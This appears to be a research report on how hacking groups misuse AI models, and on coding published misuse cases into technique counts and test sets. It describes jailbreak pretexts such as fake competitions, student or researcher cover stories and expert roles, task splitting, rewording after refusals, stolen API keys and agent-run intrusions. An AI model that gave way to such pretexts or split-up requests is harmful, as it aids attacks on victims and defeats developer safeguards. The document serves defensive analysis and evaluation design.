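In Google's November 2025 report, a China-linked actor asked Gemini to identify weaknesses in a system the actor had already compromised. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would be unsafe. The actor then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practise hacking, and Gemini gave useful help. The actor later reused this pretext in requests about phishing, exploits and web shells, which are hidden scripts for controlling a web server.

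Google pointed out that the same questions would be benign if they came from someone who was really in a competition. A test set that includes this pretext therefore also needs matching requests from real competitors. Without them, a model could score well by refusing everyone who mentions a competition.

Some actors also used academic or professional pretexts. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros posed as a student finishing a university project, and at other times as someone writing a paper or article on cybersecurity. Google reported that APT31, a group based in China, claimed to be a security researcher trying out a new tool when it asked Gemini to analyse attacks on specific American targets.

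Some actors also gave the model a role. A group that Google calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for flaws in routers and other devices. Google classes this as a simple jailbreak. But people also assign expert roles to get better answers, and UNC2814 may have wanted both effects. An analyst should therefore record a role given to the model separately from a false claim about the user.

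The developer of PROMPTSPY, a hidden remote-control program for Android phones, wrote the pretext into the program's code, so every infected phone can send it to Gemini. The pretext gives Gemini a harmless role and presents the task as a geometry problem about where items lie on a screen. The malware then turns Gemini's answers into taps and swipes on the victim's phone.

### Task splitting and changes after a refusal

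GTG-1002 combined its pretext with task splitting. According to Anthropic, the separate instances of Claude had no access to the wider plan, and each job, such as scanning a system or checking a password, looked legitimate on its own. At its busiest, its framework made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. A tester who copied one of those requests into a test set would have a harmless-looking prompt without the context that made it part of an attack.

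The Russian-speaking developer split tasks by hand, returning to the same code in several conversations. HONESTCUE does something similar automatically by prompting Gemini for only one part of what the malware needs.

Dividing work among agents counts as task splitting only if the separate jobs looked harmless. GTG-10007, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 all used teams of agents, but programmers also do this in legitimate work to finish faster. Anthropic does not say whether the separate jobs looked harmless in these cases, so task splitting is "not stated" for all three.

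The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in GTG-50014 often gave an agent a broad goal, such as using a stolen password or retrieving data from a set of targets, and let it work out the steps. Anthropic says the operators often may not have understood the systems they were attacking. A test set that included only small, carefully separated steps would not cover this approach.

Actors also changed their approach after a refusal. TEMP.Zagros and the actor with the competition story added pretexts, while the Russian-speaking developer asked for smaller pieces. Anthropic reported a similar case outside hacking, in a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. Claude pointed out the political bias in a scheme for scoring radio staff, and the operator gave the criteria neutral names but kept the scoring.

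Reports of refusals often leave out what the actor did next. UNC795, another group based in China, consulted Gemini several days a week. According to Google, the group triggered safety systems and failed to get the prohibited capabilities it wanted, but Google does not say whether it reworded its requests. Even when rewording worked in other cases, the investigators do not say how many attempts it took. A tester who gives an automated attacker ten tries, or a hundred, is therefore guessing how persistent real actors are.

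### Instructions and memory that carry over

An actor using a basic chatbot has to explain the task again in each new conversation. Agent software can avoid this by loading saved files at the start of a session. Claude's notes in GTG-1002 also let another operator take over. GTG-10007 saved standing instructions along with its records. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, wrote its workflows as "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions for Claude Code. GTG-50020 kept a separate file defining the work for each target.

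Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises a case from Google's September 2026 report in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. The agents fixed technical problems and changed IP addresses without the attacker's help. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes the instructions as preconfigured playbooks. Someone who saw only the prompt would have missed much of what the attacker told the agents.

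Analysts recording a pretext also need to account for saved files. GTG-2002, the data extortionist, kept its cover story in a file so it didn't have to repeat it with each request. Individual requests in such an operation could appear to have no pretext, even though the model had already read a false justification. To reproduce this approach, a tester needs the saved files and the earlier steps of the session as well as the latest request.

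Google said in September that it had not yet seen hackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security. In its next report, in November, Google Threat Intelligence Group said hackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous frameworks with several agents. Test sets will probably need more long autonomous sessions, even if a person still starts most of them.

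### Moving to another model

Some actors use models from more than one developer. Help Net Security reported that a China-linked espionage actor used software that let it choose between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to write exploits, draft phishing messages and fix errors. UNC5673, a China-linked group that mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software that combines accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. GTG-50029, the lone hacktivist, had agents check findings from different models.

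None of these accounts shows that the actor changed models because one had refused. Cost, usage limits or the strengths of a particular model could also explain the choice. The closest evidence comes from an influence operation that OpenAI described in February 2026. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which OpenAI said suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI did not identify a replacement model for that campaign, so the operators may have planned it themselves.

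Actors can also run a model where no developer sees their requests. The China-linked group UNC6508 attacked American medical facilities and hosted a local model in cloud systems it had compromised, according to ITPro. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* describes a China-linked actor, possibly the same one, that ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, in victims' cloud systems to get around blocks on commercial services. Even if Claude or Gemini has a high refusal rate in a test, an actor may have got the same help elsewhere.

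### Stolen keys, resellers and multiple accounts

How actors get access to a model can matter as much as how they word their requests. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to a model provider. The hacktivist in GTG-50029 searched public software packages for exposed keys, checked that they worked and rotated requests among them, which mixed the hacktivist's traffic with that of the keys' owners. Anthropic reported that the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. In GTG-50014, an attacker used one victim's key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. GTG-50020 switched to a victim's keys automatically once it had them.

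Misuse is harder to detect when it comes through a stolen key. Suppose a retailer's software sends 20,000 requests a day to a model, and a thief using the retailer's key adds 500. The thief accounts for about 2.4% of the traffic on a real business's account with a long record of harmless use. An investigator who would notice 500 suspicious requests from a new account could easily miss them here.

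Stolen access is useful for more than concealment, since the thief can sell it or run attacks at someone else's expense. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026. It also describes a theft from METR, an AI research organisation. The attacker persuaded an exposed agent to reveal its key and used the key for about three weeks, consuming credits METR valued at roughly $600,000.

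Resellers add another layer between the actor and the developer. Google found that Xanthorox, a service for cybercriminals that claimed to offer its own custom AI, ran on commercial models, including Gemini. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also stole their Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. A provider may therefore see a single account that many people are using, and even the actor may be wrong about which model it is using.

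Other actors obtained or managed accounts in bulk. Google reported that UNC6201, a China-linked group, tried to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. In OpenAI's cases, the Russian-speaking developer used several accounts, and the Korean-language operators appeared to give each account its own project. OpenAI does not say the operators did this to avoid detection, and they could have just been dividing up work. Anthropic mentions deliberate account rotation in its discussion of influence operations, but not in its September 2026 hacking cases.

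No set of prompts can represent these methods, because a prompt test only sends text to a model and grades the reply. The text is the same whether the actor goes through a reseller, opens a fifth account or uses a key stolen from a retailer, so a model that receives only the text can't base its reply on the access method.

The difference matters for safeguards outside the model, such as account bans, identity checks and monitoring over time. To test these, a developer needs simulated accounts with owners and histories, with misuse hidden among legitimate requests. It also needs to test what happens when an approved customer loses control of a key. Anthropic says some groups target outside evaluators and trusted access programmes, hoping to reach restricted models.

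### Kinds of style and access, case by case

The table covers larger operations, and smaller cases with useful details, from reports published between October 2025 and September 2026. R means reported, A means reported absent, and a dash means not stated. "No disguise" includes both ordinary and dual-use requests, and "divided accounts" means that one operation spread its work over several accounts.

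| Case | No disguise | Pretext | Task splitting | Saved context | Change after refusal | Several models | Stolen keys | Divided accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking developer | R | – | R | – | R | – | – | R |
| Korean-language operators | R | – | – | – | – | – | – | R |
| Actor with competition story | – | R | – | – | R | – | – | – |
| TEMP.Zagros | – | R | – | – | R | – | – | – |
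| PROMPTSTEAL | R | A | – | – | – | – | R (likely) | – |
| HONESTCUE | R | A | R | – | – | – | – | – |
| GTG-1002 | – | R | R | R | – | – | – | – |
| APT31 | – | R | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| UNC2814 | – | R | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| UNC5673 | – | – | – | – | – | R | – | R |
| GTG-20006 | – | – | – | R | – | – | – | – |
| GTG-50014 | – | – | – | – | – | – | R | – |
| GTG-10007 | – | – | – | R | – | – | – | – |
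| GTG-50020 | – | – | – | R | – | – | R | – |
| GTG-50029 | – | – | – | – | – | R | R | – |
| Six-hour credential theft | – | – | – | R | – | – | – | – |
| Espionage actor with three models | – | – | – | – | – | R | – | – |

Several jailbreak methods that researchers often study have no column because none of these cases documents them. One is the optimised suffix, a string of apparent nonsense that software adjusts until a model complies. Others are encodings, which hide a request in a cipher or another format, and many-example prompts, which fill the input with examples of a model giving forbidden answers.

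The nearest thing to a many-example prompt is a collection of more than 85,000 old software flaws that some hackers loaded into a model. According to Google's report, they did this to make the model better at finding flaws, not to get past a refusal. The only jailbreak in Google's list of techniques for that report is the false expert scenario. The instructions that GTG-50020 planted in an AI vendor's system also don't count as persuading a model to help with an attack, because their purpose was to steal keys.

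These methods still count as "not stated" rather than "reported absent", because no developer says it looked for them and found none. Google says the commercial models behind Xanthorox were jailbroken but doesn't explain how, and a company may have good reason not to publish a working method.

Most case reports include little or no information about how the actor persuaded the model. Anthropic describes no justification given to Claude, and no refusal by Claude, in its five main hacking cases from September 2026, which include some of the most autonomous operations on record. Google's reports from November 2025 and February 2026 together describe 14 uses of Gemini by hacking groups, counting a group twice if it appears in both. Google reports the pretext for three of them. For most of the others, it describes the task but not how the group presented it.

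Counting the other 11 as requests without a pretext would mean that 21% of uses had a pretext. Excluding the uses with no stated style would make that share far higher, so an analyst should publish the number of such uses beside any percentage.

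## Turning case reports into counts of techniques

Case reports can show that hackers use models to steal passwords, but not what share of hackers do so. To estimate that share, an analyst has to turn the reports into counts of techniques. The largest published attempt is Guru and colleagues' study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

### From prose to data

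Guru and colleagues first summarised each account's activity. They then extracted the behaviours from each summary and matched each one to an entry in ATT&CK version 18. A published misuse report is already a summary, so an outside analyst can start at the second step.

Each technique in ATT&CK has an ID, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. For example, T1587 is developing capabilities for an attack, and its sub-technique T1587.001 is developing malware.

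MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, a data file on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, is a good model for this work. It pairs technique IDs with sentences about what the group did. One sentence describes the group using Claude Code to search internal databases for user accounts and pick out those with high privileges, which MITRE labelled T1087 (account discovery). Keeping the sentence beside the label lets a second person check the label without rereading the whole report.

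Many behaviours are harder to label. Suppose a summary describes an actor who had Claude write a program to copy saved passwords and send them to a server. One coder might record only malware development, because Claude only wrote code, while another might also record credential theft and exfiltration, because the program does both.

The 832-account study seems to have used the broader approach. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) analyses a slightly earlier version of the same data, covering 793 actors up to February 2026. It says that Anthropic counted a technique whether an actor had Claude write code for it or Claude carried it out as an agent. A test designer would want to separate these cases, since a request for code may look like an ordinary programming question, while the agent's work takes place in a long session with access to a victim's systems.

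The coder also has to choose a level of detail. Guru and colleagues found 482 different entries in use, which they call "techniques" in one place and "sub-techniques" in another. The number probably includes both, because their results list T1587 and T1587.001 separately. Adding the totals for those two entries would count most malware developers twice.

### Counting by actor and by observation

Once the labels are in place, the analyst can count how many actors used a technique or how many observations of it there were. In this invented example, one observation means that one account used one technique:

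| Account | Defence evasion techniques | Lateral movement techniques |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 2 |

One account in three (33%) used a model for lateral movement, but lateral movement makes up only 2 of the 20 observations (10%). Every account used a model for defence evasion, which makes up 90% of observations. Lateral movement's share of accounts is much higher than its share of observations because account C also used many other techniques, and because ATT&CK divides some tactics into many more techniques than others.

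The same thing happened in the real data. Lateral movement appeared in 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) but made up 0.7% of the 13,873 observations. Those roughly 97 observations average just under two for each account that used it.

The actor count is better for estimating how many misusers might encounter a safeguard, while the observation count is better for describing the mix of behaviour. Percentages of observations add up to 100 when each observation has one label, but percentages of actors can add up to far more because one actor can appear in every category.

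An analyst also has to decide what counts as one observation. If each request counted as one, an actor who asked Claude to fix the same program 50 times would add 50 observations of malware development. Guru and colleagues don't seem to have counted every request. The accounts they studied averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so most observations probably record that an account used a technique at least once.

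The study also uses "actor" and "account" interchangeably, so it could count a group with several accounts more than once.

Readers easily confuse these units. El lado del mal's *Anthropic LLM ATT&CK Navigator* (2026), a Spanish-language blog post about the study's interactive chart, describes the 13,873 observations as 13,873 offensive techniques. Verizon's landing page for its report misstates a median of 15 techniques per actor as "15%".

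### What the 832 accounts used Claude for

The accounts used Claude for all 14 tactics, but mostly for preparing attacks and hiding them. These are the shares of accounts that used Claude for some of the main behaviours:

| Behaviour | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion, all techniques | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities | 69% |
| Developing malware, part of the row above | 67.3% |
| Obfuscating files or code | 64.7% |
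| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Injecting code into legitimate processes | 30.3% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Behaviour from the later stages of an attack was much less common. Privilege escalation (gaining greater control of a system), lateral movement, exfiltration and impact (damaging or disrupting systems) together made up 8.7% of observations. Attacks on company directory systems and cloud infrastructure were also less common than Guru and colleagues would expect in ordinary intrusions.

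The mix of techniques shifted slightly towards live operations during the year. Between the first and second halves, account discovery rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16, so the kind of help requested changed without becoming broader.

About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, so a test set of only chat conversations would leave out the tool that most of these actors used. But using Claude Code did not necessarily mean that Claude was attacking a live network, since the actor might have been using it to write malware.

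Verizon checked whether actors were using Claude for unusual techniques. For each observation in its version of the data, it counted how many known malicious or offensive programs in MITRE's catalogue use the same technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique used by one such program or none. Most actors wanted help with methods that defenders already knew. But the measure can't detect an entirely new technique, because the coders had to fit every behaviour into the existing catalogue.

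Counts of requests are also weak evidence of success. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, ahead of exploiting software flaws at 32%. Yet phishing's share of the breaches in Verizon's own incident data had barely changed in several years. AI may be helping attackers with phishing emails without getting more of them past the defences of the organisations in that data.

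### How ARiES scores risk

A technique count gives equal weight to a student who produces a crude piece of malware and a spy who uses similar code against a ministry. Guru and colleagues therefore gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers how clearly the actor intended harm, the actor's technical skill, intelligence about the actor and any attempts to avoid detection. Claude grades technical skill from the actor's prompts and use of tools.
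- Vulnerability, also worth up to 35 points, covers the model's ability to enable the harm and the interface that the actor used. Agentic coding tools and direct programming access score highest because they make automation easier.
- Impact, worth up to 30 points, combines scores from safety classifiers with investigators' assessment of actual or potential harm.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any part makes the total zero. That suits estimates of whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks something essential will fail. But Anthropic wanted to find accounts that deserved attention even when some part was missing.

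Suppose an actor who clearly intends harm uses Claude to build working malware, but investigators find no victim. The account might score 30 for threat, 28 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. Multiplying these scores gives 0, while adding them gives 58. Guru and colleagues also describe an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a dangerous exploit while experimenting with a coding tool. Anthropic would still want to know what its model had produced, even though the user meant no harm.

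However, very different accounts can have the same total. A skilled criminal with no known victim and a clumsy one who has caused serious damage could both score 50. An analyst should keep the three parts as separate fields where they are available.

ARiES measures how concerning a case is, partly by judgement. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Some of its correlations may also result from how the score works. For example, accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had high scores, but activity inside a victim's network may also score higher for impact.

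The researchers checked technical skill for this problem. After they removed skill from the score, skill's correlation with the remaining parts was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The accounts stayed in almost the same order, and the top six did not change places. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

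In the study, the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain some of this rise. The choice of which banned accounts to include could also affect the trend.

The increase came mostly from accounts rated medium risk. In Verizon's version of the data, fewer than 1% of the 793 actors were rated high or critical. The final study covered only 39 more accounts, so unless Anthropic rescored the earlier ones, at least nine in ten of the 832 must have been low or medium risk. The figures are much stronger evidence of a broad move into the medium category than of growth in the high and critical ones.

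### What the technique count missed in GTG-1002

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, which requires full marks in all three parts. But its ATT&CK profile, with 30 techniques across 13 tactics, was similar to those of dozens of medium-risk actors, and several low-risk actors used more techniques. Across the dataset, the correlation between risk score and number of techniques was only 0.27.

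Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group used Claude. Within each stage, Claude chose and carried out the steps itself and adapted when it encountered unfamiliar systems.

ATT&CK version 18 had entries for scanning, exploitation, credential theft and lateral movement, but none for a model linking them into one operation. Two groups could therefore have identical lists of techniques even if one typed every command by hand and the other let an agent choose each step. All 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue because the coders labelled the actions one at a time, which left out how one action led to the next.

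ARiES filled part of the gap by scoring the interface and the impact. But it doesn't score autonomy separately, so an analyst can't tell how much of the attack the model ran by itself, even from a score of 100.

### What MITRE and Verizon have changed since

Guru and colleagues asked for new ATT&CK categories covering autonomous behaviour and said that Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE. ATT&CK already had an entry for obtaining AI tools, and MITRE added others in 2026. One of these, MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), covers hackers who use AI services for reconnaissance. Its examples include a North Korean group that used language models to identify think tanks and experts to target.

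Version 20 of ATT&CK added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists the new techniques, which include giving an AI system malicious instructions (direct prompt injection) and planting them in material it will read (indirect prompt injection). A coder can now label the instructions that GTG-50020 planted in an AI vendor's evaluation system. The new entries still don't cover a model that runs an intrusion from one stage to the next. The text of MITRE's campaign entry for GTG-1002 describes the use of agents to automate operations, but the labels for account discovery or scanning would be the same if a person had done the work.

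MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a separate catalogue for AI, and El lado del mal suggests that MITRE develop it to fill the gap. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is currently a poor fit because most of the cases here involve attackers who use AI against ordinary networks.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving autonomy out of ATT&CK. According to Hermes Codex, a security website, MITRE holds that AI changes the scale and tools of an attack but not the attacker's goals. A company defending its network may need the same protection against lateral movement whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. But an AI developer's safeguards have to detect the session in which the agent is working.

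The revisions also make the study's figures harder to reuse. MITRE split defence evasion into stealth and defence impairment in version 19, five weeks before the study appeared. An analyst can't divide the study's 84.4% for defence evasion between the two new tactics, because many accounts belong in both. Obfuscation appeared in 64.7% of accounts and impairing defences in 54.9%. Since both fell within the old tactic, at least 35.2% of accounts had both (64.7 + 54.9 − 84.4). An analyst would need to relabel the individual techniques and recount the accounts.

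Verizon classifies breaches with its own scheme, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS). Its seven main categories of action are malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. These are the same as in 2024, and none is specific to AI. Verizon used ATT&CK instead for the Anthropic data.

Verizon changed how it codes remote access, which now counts as an attack on a network device instead of a server. The 2025 report listed network devices in 0.3% of breaches, but Verizon has since revised that figure to 1.5%. The 2026 figure is 5%, so comparing the two published reports shows a much larger rise than using consistent labels would.

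### Fields to add to the technique list

An analyst can keep ATT&CK for the techniques and record the missing information in separate fields. The last column shows how GTG-1002 might look:

| Field | What to record | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's contribution | Advice, code or direct action, for each technique | Mostly direct action |
| Choice of next step | Person, fixed program or model | Model within stages, people at major decisions |
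| Human approval | Points where the operation waited for a person | Exploitation, use of stolen passwords, removal of data |
| Persistence | Whether work carried over between sessions, and how | Saved records, over several days |
| Parallel targets | Most organisations attacked at the same time | Several, exact number not stated |
| Connected tools | Programs that the model could operate | Penetration testing tools |

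The first three fields cover separate aspects of autonomy that a single label can blur together. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, was hard to place on a single scale, but with these fields the coder can record that the model supplied commands, a fixed program chose the steps and nobody reviewed the output.

Persistence and parallel targets need equally careful definitions. GTG-50020 attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, but it might have attacked them one after another. The coder should record the number of targets and the period, and mark parallel targets as "not stated" unless the report says the attacks overlapped. Otherwise the coder would count a fast sequence of attacks as parallel ones.

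Two people should code a sample of the cases independently, because these fields require judgement. Their percentage agreement can mislead when a behaviour is rare. If two coders each assigned "lateral movement" to a random 6.5% of accounts, they would agree about 88% of the time, mostly because both left the label off.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. If the coders agreed on 95% of accounts, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders should also discuss each disagreement and record how they settled it, because with only a few dozen published cases, one changed label could noticeably alter the share for a rare behaviour.

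## Allowing for misuse that the reports do not show

Researchers can't recover cases that never reached them, however carefully they code the rest. An attempt to misuse a model enters the record only after passing several filters, and each filter lets some kinds of misuse through more easily than others.

### From an attempt to a published case

An attempt at misuse appears in a developer's reports only if it takes place on the developer's own service and the developer detects it. An investigator then has to examine it and find enough detail to code, and the developer has to decide to publish it.

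Reports probably over-represent conspicuous misuse, such as open requests for malware, because it is easier to detect. They also over-represent long sessions, because these provide more of the detail that reports need. Guru and colleagues left out banned accounts that lacked this detail, so an actor who asked two short questions before being banned would probably be missing from their 832 accounts.

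Published reports can also overstate some kinds of misuse. Anthropic chose its September 2026 cases because they were notable and novel, so ambitious operations are probably less common than those cases suggest. The 832 accounts, by contrast, may understate how common careful actors are. An analyst should keep the two collections separate, because pooling them would mix these errors in unknown proportions. SC Media asked AI companies to be more open about how they decide which incidents to publish.

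The filters also change over time. After the 832-account study, Anthropic expanded its classifiers and probes to catch techniques associated with high risk scores. Its next dataset may therefore contain more lateral movement even if hackers don't ask for it more often. Anthropic also added safeguards to its most capable models that block requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive. If an actor gives up after being blocked, investigators have much less to describe.

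This makes it hard to tell why Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The safeguards may have stopped attempts early, hackers may have preferred models that refused less, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Anthropic also restricted public access to Mythos Preview after announcing it in April, as Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) note in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*.

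The recorded cases involve actors using Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, with the safeguards around those models. Someone who can get help from Opus by giving a one-line pretext has no reason to try anything more elaborate. The same person might work much harder to get help from Fable, so the record may understate how much effort people will put into getting past a stricter model.

### How uneven detection changes the shares

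In this hypothetical example, hackers make equal use of crude requests and split tasks, but the developer catches them at very different rates:

| | Crude requests | Split tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share caught | 50% | 5% |
| Cases in the record | 500 | 50 |
| Share of the record | 91% | 9% |

A test designer who copied the last row would include ten crude requests for every split task, although real hackers use both equally often.

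The distortion comes from the difference between the two rates. If the developer caught only 5% of each kind, the record would be small but the share of each kind would be correct. Differences at successive filters multiply. Suppose investigators could code every crude case but only half of the split ones, because the harmless-looking pieces were hard to connect. The record would then hold 500 crude cases and 25 split ones, and the share of split cases would fall below 5%.

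An analyst who knew the catch rates could correct the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. Here, 500 / 0.5 and 50 / 0.05 both give 1,000. But a developer can't work out these rates from the cases it caught. It would have to run mock attacks on its own service and count how many its systems flagged, or have people review a random sample of accounts that nobody had flagged.

### Misuse through uncensored models

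When a hacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the model's developer has no logs to examine. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only GTG-1002's use of Claude, although it thought the case probably reflected how attackers use other leading models.

Developers sometimes learn a little about misuse of other developers' models. OpenAI learned from the status reports of the user who had planned a campaign against Japan's prime minister that the operators were running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen locally. It would not have learned this from a more discreet user.

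Uncensored models, which lack the training or filters that make other models refuse, are easy to find. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for them on Hugging Face, which hosted more than 700,000 models. Testing every one was impractical, so they collected 17,104 likely candidates and mapped which models were built from others and which datasets they were trained on. A model trained on a collection of harmful answers, for instance, was probably uncensored.

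Their software, trained on models whose status was already known, classified 11,598 of the candidates as uncensored. The researchers then gave harmful prompts to 84 of these models and confirmed that all 84 were uncensored. On average, the 84 answered 69% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23% for a group of censored models. For prompts about malware, the figures were 89% and 30%.

The total of 11,598 models is a lower bound because the search covered only one site. However, about three-quarters of them are compressed versions of others, so the number of distinct models is much smaller. Many were made for sexual content or general uncensored chat, and only 413 advertised offensive cybersecurity. Downloads are also a poor measure of crime, since the most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general model released without moderation.

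Lin and colleagues found fewer signs of hackers using these models. Of 52 web applications built on them, 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also searched three underground forums and found 32 relevant listings, of which 20 promoted applications and the rest shared instructions for building one. This is good evidence that criminals can get uncensored models, but much weaker evidence of what criminals have done with them.

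The study's data ends in July 2025, and small models have improved since. According to Happe and colleagues, autonomous penetration testing until recently required leading models that developers offer only through their own services, but newer research suggests that small models can perform competitively. Happe and colleagues also found few neutral statistics on model use of any kind, so nobody can say what share of AI-assisted hacking the developers' reports miss.

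How much this gap matters depends on the purpose of the test set. A set for testing Claude's safeguards should represent the people who attack Claude, which excludes hackers who are content with a local model. Those hackers might turn to Claude for a harder task, though, and after using an uncensored model they would have had little practice in disguising requests. A set meant to represent all AI-assisted hacking would need evidence from sources other than AI developers.

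### Operations found by outside security firms

Security firms can discover an operation from the victim's side, whatever model the attacker used. On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig published what it considered the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent entered an exposed server through a known flaw, gathered passwords and keys, and attacked a separate production database. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying.

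Sysdig inferred the model's role from what the attack left behind. The code was full of plain-language comments explaining each step, which people rarely write in disposable programs. The agent sent a working 15-line correction 31 seconds after one failed login. It also acted on text planted in the target system in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

But Sysdig had no access to the agent's instructions or configuration, and it didn't know where the database password came from. It also couldn't tell whether the model had invented the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. The address is a common example in developer documentation, but it also belongs to a live wallet.

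CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026) reports that Sysdig found evidence of several models and that the agent accessed keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. Stealing a key doesn't show that the attacker used that company's model, however. Clark told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers.

Others were more cautious about the case. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) cites a colleague at the security firm Expel who thought an unskilled person was directing the model. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* notes that nobody had independently confirmed the attack and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Later that month, Mascellino's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (2026)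 reported a second campaign with new malware. An analyst could enter both campaigns under one actor and mark the attack style "not stated".

Outside firms also have a detection bias, since they probably find careless users of AI models more often than careful ones. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the security firm Volexity on a suspected China-linked group. Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models, based on the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns, but said that no single piece of evidence could prove it. An attacker who checks the model's output and removes its comments would leave fewer of these signs.

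The two kinds of investigator therefore fill different fields in the case list:

| Evidence | AI developer | Outside security firm |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and pretexts | Usually available | Rarely available |
| Model used | Known for its own service | Often uncertain |
| Actions on the victim's systems | Visible if the model carried them out | Often visible |
| Damage to the victim | Often known only from the actor's account | Often visible |
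| Use of private or open models | Mostly invisible | Visible if it leaves traces |

### Criticism of the published cases

Even a published case may be incomplete or exaggerated. Security researchers criticised Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002 on both grounds.

Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that other organisations can search their networks for. He also said defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with partners. Private sharing may help the partners, but it doesn't let anyone else check the account. Anthropic's September 2026 report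 gives more detail in at least one case, naming GTG-20006's malware and including a section of indicators.

Server addresses are of little use to someone designing a test set, except to verify the case. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had intervened or where the model had failed. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, which are more relevant to a tester because they are needed to reproduce an attack style.

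Some evidence supported the critics' claim of exaggeration. Anthropic's online summary first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The summary also says that people were needed at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign, which could suggest that people did very little.

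Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. Claude then had to wait for a person to review its list of a target's systems before it could start testing them. Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude, but said Anthropic hadn't called it fully automatic because it still needed a human operator. The two accounts are compatible if the "autonomy" field covers only the attack and a separate field records the preparation.

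News coverage can add its own errors, so analysts should take numbers from the original report. CyberScoop's article begins by saying that the group breached at least 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic said that the group targeted about 30 and got into a few.

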